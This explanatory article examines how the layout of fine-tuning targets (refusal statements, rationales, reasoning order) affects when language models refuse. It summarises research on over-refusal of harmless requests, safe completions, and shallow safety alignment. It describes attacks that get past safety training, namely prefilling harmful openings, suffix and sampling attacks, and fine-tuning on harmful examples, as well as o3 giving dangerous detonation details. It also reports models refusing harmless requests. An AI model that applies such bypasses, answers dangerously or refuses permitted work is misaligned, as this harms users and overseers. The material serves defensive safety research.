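# Shaping the format of training targets to align language models

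## Training targets and the choices in laying them out

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing (pretraining), then on a much smaller set of examples that show how an assistant ought to respond. Each example pairs an input, such as a user's question, with a training target, which is the text the model learns to produce. A target's content is what it tells the reader, and its format is its parts, their order, its opening words and its genre. Two targets can decline the same request for the same reason but differ in format because one opens with an apology and the other with the reason.

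The format of training targets matters to alignment, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Developers use these targets to teach a model much of its behavior, including when to refuse, and changing their layout can alter both which requests the model refuses and how it words its refusals.

### How fine-tuning uses a target

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to assign each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining only improves these predictions, so the result is not yet an assistant. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) gives the example of a pretrained model that continues a question with more questions.

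Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same next-token prediction to the example outputs. For an input x and a target with tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, training lowers the loss

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

where the sum runs over the target tokens and y_<t stands for all the target tokens before position t. A term is close to zero when the model already gave the right token a high probability, and large when it did not. Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, start from this conventional loss, in which every token of the response counts equally.

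A trainer can also choose which tokens count toward the loss. Loss masking multiplies each token's loss by 1 or 0. The model still reads a token with a 0, but that token adds nothing to the loss. Trainers commonly mask the prompt because, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model should learn to write responses, and loss on the prompt can lead it to memorise users' questions instead.

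A loss mask can also exclude part of the target. Shi and colleagues trained models on targets with tagged reasoning and answer parts, and in one condition computed the loss only on the answer tokens. Answers became more accurate in four of five models, but the models followed the layout less reliably. On a set of school maths problems, Qwen3-8B-Base (an open model from Alibaba) produced the required tags 99.8% of the time when trained with loss on all target tokens, and 59.1% of the time with loss only on the answer. Evidently, seeing the layout in context did not teach the model to reproduce it as reliably as computing the loss on its tokens did.

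### One harmful request, five targets

Suppose a training set contains a harmless request, "How do I break in a new pair of boots?", and a harmful one, "How do I break into my neighbour's flat while she is away?" The target for the boots can simply advise wearing them indoors for an hour a day, with thick socks, before any long walk. The trainer has more options when writing a target for the harmful request. All five of these targets decline it.

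| Format | Target |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. |
| Refusal plus reason | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. Entering someone's home without permission is burglary, and it could put you both in danger. |
| Reason only | Entering someone's home without permission is burglary, and it could put you both in danger. |
| Reasoning, then answer | *Reasoning:* The flat belongs to someone else, and the user has picked a time when she is out. Nothing suggests that she agreed. Instructions would help with a burglary, so I should decline. *Answer:* I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. |
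| Answer, then self-check | *Answer:* I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. *Check:* The answer describes no way of getting in, so it needs no change. |

The stock sentence "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is a refusal statement. The sentence about burglary is a rationale, text that gives reasons for an answer. Reasoning that a model writes before its final answer is called chain of thought.

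Format matters partly because earlier tokens become the context for later ones. A model trained on the bare refusal has only the request to base its first words on when it generates "I'm sorry" or "Wear them indoors", and the two requests share most of their opening words. With reasoning first, the model generates "I'm sorry" after text that states whose flat it is and that she has not agreed. A self-check after the answer can't change that answer, but training on the check could still affect future answers less directly, since the same weights produce both.

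Length also matters, because longer parts supply more terms to the loss. In a target with 300 reasoning tokens and 15 answer tokens, the answer supplies 15 of the 315 terms, about 5%. The imbalance can be much larger in real data. In *Balanced Thinking*, Perek, Wiesel and colleagues (2026) cite a dataset of questions about images whose reasoning averages 150 times the length of the answer, which leaves the answer less than 1% of the terms. They blame this imbalance for models that reason fluently and then answer wrongly, and they change the loss to average over each part separately.

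That 5% is a share of the terms, and the share of the learning may be quite different. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the formula for the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the model. With respect to the model's raw score for the correct token, the gradient is p − 1, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token, so it shrinks toward zero as p nears 1. A token at probability 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss, while a token at 0.1 adds about 2.3, as much as about 230 tokens at 0.99. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) studied long reasoning targets and found that most tokens had low loss, while a small tail of high-loss tokens supplied the main signal. The most common tokens in that tail were ones that turn the reasoning in a new direction. Routine arithmetic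 such as "3 + 2 = 5" contributed little.

A stock refusal sentence is presumably an extreme case. After training on a few hundred copies, the model's probability of "sorry" following "I'm" is close to 1, and most of the remaining loss comes from predicting whether the sentence begins.

### Separating format from content

Researchers can vary a training target's content and layout separately, to some extent. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, altered 4,618 correct maths solutions with long reasoning in different ways and fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter model on each version. The model averaged 56.7% on four maths benchmarks before training and 66.3% after training on the intact solutions. It still reached 63.1% after training on solutions with wrong final answers, and 62.0% after training on solutions with 70% of their digits replaced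 at random. Shuffling all the reasoning steps eliminated the gain (56.1%), and deleting them reduced the score to 49.5%, below the model's score before training.

Li and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can learn a great deal from the arrangement of a target whose details are wrong. They go further and conclude that structure matters and content hardly does, but accuracy fell to 2.7% when they replaced every digit. It is also unclear what "structure" means here, since shuffling the steps of an argument damages its logic as well as its layout.

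A model can learn to reproduce a format without performing better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solves some arithmetic problems better if it first writes filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports fine-tuning another model, Qwen3-235B, on such outputs to try to give it the same ability, with loss on either the whole output or the answer alone. Qwen3-235B learned to write the filler, but it was no more accurate with it than without. In *Less is More Tokens* (2025), models trained on shortened reasoning learned to write brief, tidy reasoning, but they often got the answer wrong and did worse than before training. Reproducing a format well is therefore weak evidence that a model has acquired the skill behind it.

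A trainer can change a model's behaviour in three ways. The first is to rewrite the targets. The second is to keep the targets and change the loss, by masking some tokens or giving them more weight. The third is to change the model's architecture, for instance by adding a separate component that judges whether a request is harmful. Different methods can serve the same purpose. For example, a trainer who worries that long reasoning outweighs the answer in training could shorten the reasoning or reweight the loss.

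### Producing targets by context distillation

People can write targets by hand, but trainers often have a model write them. In context distillation, the trainer puts an instruction in front of each request, for example "Decline to help with crimes, give the reason in one sentence and do not apologise", and collects the model's responses. The trainer then fine-tunes the model on the requests and responses without the instruction. Afterwards the model tends to respond as though the instruction were still there.

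*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) gave an early formal statement of the idea, with the loss

L(θ) = D_KL(p_0(X | C) || p_θ(X))

Here C is the context, p_0 the original model and p_θ the model in training. D_KL is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Fine-tuning on responses sampled from p_0 given C lowers the same quantity on average, because the two losses differ only by a constant.

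The trainer also decides how much of each response to keep. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), the model first worked through a task on a scratch-pad, following a prompt with detailed instructions. The researchers kept only the final answer and trained the same model to give it directly from a shorter prompt. If they had also kept the scratch-pad work, the targets would have had reasoning before the answer. Deliberative alignment uses targets of this kind, with reasoning about written safety rules.

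When SFT uses targets written in advance, the model learns to predict each token after a correct beginning, but in use it has to continue from its own text. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, address this mismatch by letting the model respond without the context, then moving its token probabilities closer to those of a teacher model that sees the context. They tested this with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) for classifying harmful text. The small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 30.7% without the prompt and 69.5% with it. Without the prompt, it scored 83.3% after ordinary context distillation and 83.1% after the newer method. On two larger models, the newer method scored one to two and a half points higher than ordinary context distillation.

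Such gains do not necessarily mean that the model has learned the information in the context. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) examined generic instructions with no task knowledge and traced part of the newer method's benefit to the teacher's more confident next-token predictions.

### Where reinforcement learning comes in

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own outputs, a rule or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The model has no target text to copy, but trainers can still reward a particular layout. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, sampled 16 outputs for each question and compared each output's score with the group's average. For the first version, R1-Zero, the score gave equal weight to a correct answer and to a format reward for placing the reasoning between designated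 tags.

More often, the model learns the layout in an SFT stage before RL. R1-Zero skipped that stage and reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore began with SFT on thousands of examples in a conversational style and ran RL afterwards. With weaker models, RL without SFT can fail outright. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), every RL run that started from the base version of Llama 3.2 without SFT failed to improve, because the model could not follow instructions well enough. *ACLArena* (2026) found that on search tasks, RL without SFT produced fewer outputs in a valid format and more that broke off early.

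RL then selects among the layouts the model learned in earlier training. *Echo Chamber* (2025) followed a small model whose pretraining data contained solutions in two styles. At the start of RL, the model wrote 62% of its solutions in one style and 28% in the other, but within one pass through the data it settled on the rarer, more accurate style. When the researchers doubled the share of the more common style in pretraining, the model settled on that style instead and performed worse. RL does not always converge on a single style. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL led the model to use different strategies for different types of problem, though these strategies also came from its earlier training data.

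### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

Changing a target's format usually changes its length and content too. In the burglary example, the refusal with a reason is about three times as long as the bare refusal, and it adds a fact about the law. If a model trained on it behaved better, the cause could be the layout, the added fact or the extra loss terms. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tests refusal statements and rationales separately, and it includes most of the controls that a study of format needs.

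- Every version of the data should contain the same requests and the same surrounding material. Kim and Kim used 256 safety examples and 1,024 general ones throughout.
- The parts that remain should keep their wording, and one writer should produce all the versions. Kim and Kim had a language model cut out the statement or the rationale with minimal edits. Where an original response gave no reason, however, their instructions told it to write one, so some of the content was new.
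- Length needs a control of its own. Kim and Kim added a version with only the first sentence of each rationale, which brought it close to the length of a bare refusal. Matching the number of examples gives the longer format more loss terms, and matching the number of tokens gives the shorter format more requests, so neither choice is neutral.
- A dummy part helps to separate the meaning of a component from its mere presence. Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale to see what a fixed opening does when it refuses nothing.
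- The loss mask should be identical. *MathShikkha* (2026) trained small models on Bangla maths problems, with either the answer alone or reasoning plus the answer as the target, and counted only response tokens in both conditions. A different mask for each would have mixed the effect of the target with the effect of the mask.
- The starting model and the training settings should match, and repeated runs help to rule out chance. Kim and Kim chose base models, because an instruction-tuned model has already learned from somebody else's targets.
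- The grader has to judge what the output does, whatever its layout. On harmless requests, Kim and Kim's grader counted an output with any disclaimer as a refusal, even if the information followed. Human raters largely agreed with its verdicts, but under such a rule a model that apologises and then helps scores the same as one that does not help at all.

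## What a fixed refusal sentence teaches

Safety training can lead a model to refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. After learning to refuse "How do I shoot someone?", a model may also refuse "Where can I shoot a good photo?" This is called a false refusal, or over-refusal, and it usually happens when a harmless request resembles a harmful one. It can happen even if every refusal in the training data was correct.

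One possible cause is the refusal sentence itself. If hundreds of harmful requests all have the target "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", the model can lower its loss by learning which words tend to come before that sentence. Words like "shoot" and "kill" are probably easier to detect than the user's intent.

### How refusals spread to harmless requests

A training step on one request also changes the model's responses to others, because the same weights produce them all. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, approximate this effect as

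ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

Here x is a harmful request in the training data, y is the refusal, and x′ is another request. K measures how similarly the model's outputs for the two requests depend on its weights. The higher K is, the more of what the model learns from x carries over to x′. Lu and colleagues apply this analysis only to the first token of a response, because that token largely determines whether the model refuses.

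The researchers tracked K for 25 harmful requests, 25 harmless lookalikes with risky wording and 25 ordinary requests. K stayed high between the harmful requests and the lookalikes throughout training. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, learned to refuse over 90% of harmful requests but also refused more than 20% of the lookalikes. In a smaller model, the probability of refusing even an ordinary request, such as one about how hurricanes form, rose to about 10% for part of training.

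Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, look at the gradients. For a harmless request, let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of a helpful answer. A small training step on harmful examples changes m by about

Δm ≈ η ⟨g_refuse − g_help, ḡ⟩

where η is the learning rate and ḡ is the average gradient of the harmful examples. The other two gradients are those that would teach the model to refuse the harmless request (g_refuse) or to answer it (g_help). The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. So if ḡ is more closely aligned with g_refuse than with g_help, learning to refuse harmful requests makes a refusal of the harmless one more likely too. A sufficient condition for this held for 70% to 84% of the harmless lookalikes that Chen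 and colleagues tested, on three chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

They attribute part of the problem to repetition. Because refusals are so alike, harmful examples have similar gradients, which add up instead of cancelling out. This is plausible, but neither group varied the wording of the refusals, so their experiments can't show that a fixed sentence makes the problem worse.

### Splitting the refusal from its reason

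Kim and Kim changed the refusals. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, training separate models on the refusal statement, the rationale or both. Responses in the original dataset usually included both. In a sample of 256, 222 opened with a refusal and then explained it.

The table gives the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B fulfilled after training on each kind of target. Higher is better for XSTest and OKTest, which contain harmless requests that sound risky, and lower is better for AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, which contain harmful ones.

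| Safety target | XSTest | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Statement in the middle of the rationale | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Rationale, then statement | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Statement only | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Rationale only | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Rationale only, generic | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
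| Rationale only, naming the request | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| One of 15 refusals, then rationale | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| First sentence of the rationale only | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

With the usual layout, the model fulfilled only 39% of the harmless XSTest requests. Without the refusal statement, it fulfilled 71%, and the other three models also did best with the rationale alone. Llama scored lower with the refusal statement followed by a rationale than with the refusal statement alone.

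The wording of the rationale also mattered. For a request about making counterfeit money, the specific rationale begins "Counterfeiting money is illegal", while the generic one refers to "this kind of behavior". Llama's compliance on XSTest was 0.80 with specific rationales and 0.66 with generic ones. The two kinds of rationale differ in content, and the result suggests that a model learns more about harm from a target that names the harmful act.

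More safety data made the stock sentence more damaging. When Kim and Kim increased the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048, Llama's XSTest compliance fell from 0.48 to 0.16 with statements only but barely changed with rationales only (0.71 to 0.70). Qwen's compliance did fall with rationales only, from 0.65 to 0.54, but it was still far above the 0.20 that Qwen reached with statements.

Dropping the statement made the models slightly less safe. Llama's rate of compliance with harmful requests stayed at 0.02 on AdvBench but rose from 0.02 to 0.06 on MaliciousInstruct. Mistral's rose from 0.01 to 0.04 on AdvBench and from 0.00 to 0.06 on MaliciousInstruct, and with specific rationales it reached 0.06 and 0.08, respectively. Part of this increase may come from the grading, since the judge counted even an indirect attempt to help as compliance. When GPT-5.1 graded the same comparison,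 Llama's rationale-only model had compliance rates of 0.00 on AdvBench and 0.02 on MaliciousInstruct.

Kim and Kim also tried four sets of harder tests, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Training on refusal statements alone was the least robust approach, at least for Llama. The model fulfilled an average of 25% of these requests after that training, compared with 21% after training on both statements and rationales and 20% after training on rationales alone.

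### Which controls isolate format

Removing the refusal statement from a target changes its content as well as its format, because the target no longer includes an explicit refusal. Moving the statement is closer to a pure change of format, since the sentences stay almost the same. Even so, Llama's XSTest compliance was 0.39 with the statement at the start, 0.58 in the middle and 0.60 at the end. When the refusal comes later, the model can base it on what it has already written about the request.

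Putting "Thank you for asking!" before each rationale reduced Llama's XSTest compliance from 0.71 to 0.44, almost as low as with a real refusal. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, a model trained this way recommended a plumber, while a rationale-only model explained how to use epoxy putty. Presumably the model had learned from the safety examples that a warning follows the phrase. Qwen's compliance fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with the polite opening and to 0.37 with the refusal. So a fixed opening accounts for most of the drop in compliance caused by the refusal in Llama, but well under half of it in Qwen.

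If repetition is the problem, varying the refusal should help. Kim and Kim wrote 15 versions in different styles, such as "That's not something I can provide guidance on", and kept the rationales unchanged. Llama's compliance rose from 0.39 to 0.55, half the improvement from removing the refusal statement. Gemma showed no gain, and Mistral's gain came with a rise in harmful compliance on AdvBench from 0.01 to 0.10. Fifteen versions may be too few, or it may matter that they all still open the response with a refusal.

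The keyword experiment most directly tests whether refusal is linked to surface words. Kim and Kim trained five models on rationales for the same 256 harmful requests. Each model also saw refusal statements for the roughly 51 requests containing one chosen word, which was different for each model. They then tested each model on 50 harmless requests for each of the five words. When the chosen word was "shoot", Llama's compliance with harmless "shoot" requests fell from 0.88 to 0.72, while its compliance with "drug" requests stayed at 0.80. The evidence is weaker for two of the words. With "kill", compliance fell from 0.82 to 0.76, a difference of three requests. Compliance with "money" requests fell from 0.60 to 0.36 when "money" was the chosen word, but it also fell to 0.42 in each of the other four models.

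The first of two further analyses measured the entropy of the trained models' first token, which is close to zero when a model is nearly certain how to begin. On harmful requests, Llama's average entropy was 0.04 after training on both the refusal sentence and the rationale, and 1.11 after training on rationales only, about what three equally likely first tokens would give. On XSTest, the averages were 0.25 and 0.84, respectively. Training on a fixed opening would produce low entropy in any case, so this result alone is weak evidence about the role of surface words.

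In the second analysis, Kim and Kim blanked out one token of the request at a time to see how much the entropy changed. They sorted the results by hand for 79 XSTest requests. When the targets contained both parts, Llama relied mainly on risky words in 61% of cases and on meaningless tokens in another 30%. When the targets contained only rationales, it relied on meaningful parts of the request in 99% of cases. This fits the surface-word explanation, although sorting tokens into "risky" and "meaningful" takes some judgement.

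Length does not explain the gap. The first sentence of a rationale averages 98 characters and a refusal statement 89, yet Llama's XSTest compliance was 0.74 after training on the former and 0.48 after training on the latter. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the test requests didn't help much either. With that prompt, compliance was 0.41 after training on both rationales and refusal statements, and 0.72 after training on rationales only. This control changed the prompt, not the training targets, so it doesn't show what would happen if the targets began with reasoning.

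### How far the results extend

Most of these experiments used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, but the pattern held in the larger models Kim and Kim tried. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, fulfilled 50% of XSTest requests after training on both parts and 75% after training on rationales only. They also found the same ordering without fine-tuning, when they put a few example responses of each kind in the prompt.

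The training was much simpler than a commercial developer's, with no RL and at most 2,048 safety examples. Meta's own chat version of Llama-3.1-8B fulfilled 85% of XSTest requests, more than any version in the table, with harmful compliance of 0.07 on AdvBench and 0.04 on MaliciousInstruct. Meta has not published enough about its training to show why, but a full training process can evidently avoid much of the problem. These models also answer without reasoning first, and false refusals in reasoning models may have other causes.

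The automated judge is a bigger concern because it counts any response with a disclaimer as a refusal. A model trained on apologies may well apologise more, so some of the gap could come from responses that apologise and then answer the question. The human raters who agreed with the judge saw only outputs from a rationale-only model, so it is unclear how well the judge grades the other models' responses. GPT-5.1 reproduced the main pattern, but it followed the same grading rules.

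### Refusal triggers

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, look for the cause in the requests instead. A harmful request usually contains harmless wording too. Someone who wants help making a fake testimonial video might say "can you help me" and "create a video", and training pairs these phrases with a refusal along with the rest of the request. Xue and colleagues call this harmless wording refusal triggers.

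To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from the training requests and keep the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They used a mix of refusals and helpful answers to train a version of Llama 3 that had been modified to refuse less. The model refused 4% of the cleaned-up requests before training and 71% afterwards. The trained model refused 45% of looser rewrites that dropped details such as the filing cabinet.

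The remedy was to add the cleaned-up requests to the training data with helpful answers. With 248 such examples, the model refused 21% of ordinary chat requests, compared with 57% when the helpful data was instead about 22,000 general examples from the Alpaca dataset. On school maths problems, refusals fell from 96% to 1%. A small number of relevant examples evidently helped far more than a large number of general ones. However, the model also fulfilled 8% of the harmful requests in one test set, up from 1%.

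This explanation is compatible with Kim and Kim's. Xue and colleagues changed the requests and kept refusals as the targets, while Kim and Kim changed only the targets. Both found a link between harmless words and refusing, and changing either the requests or the targets can weaken it.

Results from RL, where the model has no fixed refusal to copy, suggest that a stock sentence is not the only cause of needless refusals. With Alpaca as the helpful data, the model that Xue and colleagues trained by RL refused no maths problems and only 7% of ordinary chat requests, but it refused 98% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench's hard set, which closely resemble harmful ones. Copying may therefore better explain why refusals spread to unrelated topics than why models refuse harmless requests that look harmful. The comparison is rough because SFT and RL differ in many other ways. The scoring also relied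 only on phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so it would miss refusals worded differently.

### From hard refusals to safe completions

In 2025 OpenAI moved away from training its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show that the old approach left models too sensitive to how a request was worded. They asked OpenAI's o3 for the battery type, wire length and other details needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. When the request read like an engineering problem, o3 gave a full and dangerous answer. When they reworded it to sound slightly more suspicious, o3 replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

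The new method, safe completion, judges the response instead of the user's apparent intent. In the SFT stage, the targets show three kinds of response: a full answer, a limited answer without operational detail, or a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives. In the RL stage, each response gets a score for safety, s, and one for helpfulness, h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = h × s

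A seriously unsafe response receives no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal receives little, because it is safe but unhelpful. A refusal can still receive a good reward if it includes a clear explanation and a useful suggestion.

Yuan and colleagues compared a safe-completion model with a refusal-trained model that differed only in its safety training. Human reviewers judged the models' responses to 2,000 requests, mostly about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. The safe-completion model also received the worst safety rating a third less often. Reviewers found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

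Helpfulness scores from an automated grader rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that increase is due to the scale, on which a bare refusal gets the lowest score and any useful explanation scores higher.

The gains were larger between OpenAI's released models, o3 and GPT-5, though these differ in many ways besides safety training. On biology requests that could lead to serious misuse, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

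Safe completion is therefore good evidence that a developer can keep its models safe without stock refusals. It is weaker evidence about the effect of format, because the method also changes the reward and the permitted content.

### The case for clear refusals

OpenAI kept some refusals. If a user says "I want to blow up this building", its policy is for the model to decline politely, even if the information requested would otherwise be allowed. The controlled comparison gives some reason for caution, because the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activity, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less severe.

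A clear refusal also tells the user that the model won't help. When asked how to blow up a house, one of Kim and Kim's rationale-only models replied that this was illegal and dangerous but never said that it would not help. Most people would understand that reply as a refusal, but if the request were less obviously harmful, a user might think the model had misunderstood and try again. Explicit refusals are also easier for software to count, which helps developers monitor a model.

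*ALTSTEER* (2026) argues for making refusals more explanatory and constructive without moving the line between refusing and complying. OpenAI's training example does something similar. Its target response to a question about shoplifting earbuds first says that the model can't give advice on taking things without paying, then explains why and suggests saving up for a pair. The refusal is plain, but its opening sentence names the act, so it would not fit every harmful request.

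Another option is to keep the stock sentence but move it to the end, after the reason for refusing. In Kim and Kim's results for Llama, this recovered about two-thirds of the XSTest compliance lost by opening with a refusal. Compared with refusing first, harmful compliance was unchanged at 0.02 on AdvBench and rose from 0.02 to 0.04 on MaliciousInstruct.

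## Refusals that begin after the first words

A response that gives a reason before refusing is still safe from the first word. But sometimes a model has already started to comply with a harmful request. Ordinary safety data doesn't cover this case, because the model refuses from the start in every target response to a harmful request.

A response can begin by agreeing to a harmful request for several reasons. Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so they occasionally open this way by chance. Some jailbreaks are designed to produce such an opening. Users can also write the first words of the response themselves, which researchers call prefilling. Some services allow this, and anyone running a model on their own computer can do it.

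### Shallow safety alignment

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) describe a weakness they call shallow safety alignment. Safety training changes a model's predictions mostly over the first few tokens of a response, so a response that starts badly tends to continue badly.

Their first experiment started the responses of base models, which have had no safety training, with refusal phrases. On 330 harmful requests, the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses 68.6% of the time. The rate fell to 16.4% when the response had to begin with "I cannot", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had learned from pretraining alone how a refusal usually continues. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by changing the opening. The chat version of the same model opened 96.1% of its responses with "I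 cannot" or "I apologize".

To see where training had changed the predictions, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to the same requests. At each position k in an answer they calculated

D_KL(p_chat(· | x, h_<k) || p_base(· | x, h_<k))

Here x is the request and h_<k is the part of the harmful answer before token k, which both models receive as input. For both Llama and Gemma, the KL divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Well into a harmful answer, the chat model predicted much the same words as a model with no safety training.

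The chat model's behaviour fits this measurement. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful responses when it started its answers from scratch. When the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, it gave a harmful response 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens the rate rose to 57.0%.

A model like this can look safe in ordinary tests because the probability of a whole harmful response is a product:

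p(h | x) = p(h_1 | x) × p(h_>1 | x, h_1)

If training reduces the probability of a harmful response's first token, h_1, to zero, the probability of the whole response is also zero, even if the model would certainly write the rest after that token. Fine-tuning can also easily remove this protection. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its predictions for the first few tokens changed most, and six training steps raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%.

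### Why ordinary refusal targets have this effect

Qi and colleagues point out that neither of the usual training stages gives the model practice at recovering from a harmful start. In SFT, people write the example responses, and nobody naturally writes half of a harmful answer and then declines. In RL, once the model almost always opens with a refusal, training rarely penalises what would follow a harmful start.

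Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add that the model learns little from the later tokens of a refusal. They assume that after enough tokens of a response, the base model gives each correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. They prove that the gradient of the model's predictions at those positions is less than C√(2ε), where C bounds how strongly the model's raw scores depend on its weights.

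Their measurements support a weaker version of this. In two Llama base models, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening words, but only to around 0.5. By the formula p − 1, a token at 0.5 still has half the maximum gradient on its own raw score, so the model learns less from later tokens than from the opening, but still learns something. Perhaps the bigger problem is that later tokens in an ordinary target always follow a refusal. The model learns to continue refusing, which doesn't help when the text so far is a harmful answer.

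Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, also trace the weakness to gradients. They argue that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they influence every later prediction, while a late token contributes only to its own loss term. To find where training has fallen short, they count "base-favored tokens", which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. In harmful contexts they counted about 45 at early positions and 35 at later ones, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts.

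These counts are hard to interpret. Each model's probabilities sum to 1, so whenever the two models differ, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability. Most of the tokens Bach and colleagues found were punctuation and formatting, and the counts were highest at early positions, where safety training had changed the model most.

In a more informative test, they lowered the score of each base-favoured token as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated text, in proportion to the gap between the two models. With four tokens prefilled, the attack success rate (the share of adversarial harmful requests that a model fulfils) fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. This suggests that safety training had moved the later predictions in the right direction, but not far enough.

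### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues' remedy is to put bad starts into the training data. Each of their safety recovery examples comes from a triple (x, h, r) of a harmful request, a harmful response and a refusal. For the burglary request, the triple might be:

- x: "How do I break into my neighbour's flat while she is away?"
- h: "Sure, here is a plan for the evening", followed by the plan
- r: "I can't help with that. Entering someone's home without permission is burglary."

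The trainer picks a number k, places the first k tokens of h after the request, and trains the model to continue with r. Half the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise k is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100. If each word counts as one token, three draws might look like this:

| k | Start of the response, which the model only reads | Continuation it learns to write |
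|---|---|---|
| 0 | (nothing) | I can't help with that. Entering someone's home... |
| 2 | Sure, here | I can't help with that. Entering someone's home... |
| 6 | Sure, here is a plan for | I can't help with that. Entering someone's home... |

A loss mask excludes the first k tokens, so the model does not learn to write the harmful beginning. The full loss is

L = −α E[log p(r | x, h_≤k)] − (1 − α) E[log p(y′ | x′)]

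where E stands for an average over examples. The second term uses harmless requests x′ with the model's own earlier responses y′, which discourages other changes in its behaviour. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2 and used 256 triples.

The join between the two parts is deliberately abrupt. No one would write "Sure, here is a plan for I can't help with that", and a model would hardly ever produce it unprompted, so the example has to be constructed.

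The table shows attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after this training. The suffix attack adds text, found by automated search, to the end of a request. The sampling attack varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its tokens.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 harmful tokens prefilled | 51.5% | 2.9% |
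| 20 harmful tokens prefilled | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 harmful tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Sampling, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Sampling, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The KL divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, as expected if the training had affected more than the first words of the response. General ability declined only slightly. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8 to 49.5, and its scores on five other benchmarks changed by less than 1.5 points.

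Prefilling is the attack most like the training examples, and the defence against it was strong at every prefill length tested. The suffix attack still succeeded almost a fifth of the time. The trained model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. To counter this, Qi and colleagues propose a separate loss that limits changes to the first few tokens.

### Refusing at any position

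A recovery example shows the model only one switch from harmful text to a refusal. Decoupled Refusal Training, introduced in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024), adds a loss term for every position in the harmful response:

L = −E[log p(r | x, h_<k)] − E[Σ_t log p("sorry" | x, h_<t)]

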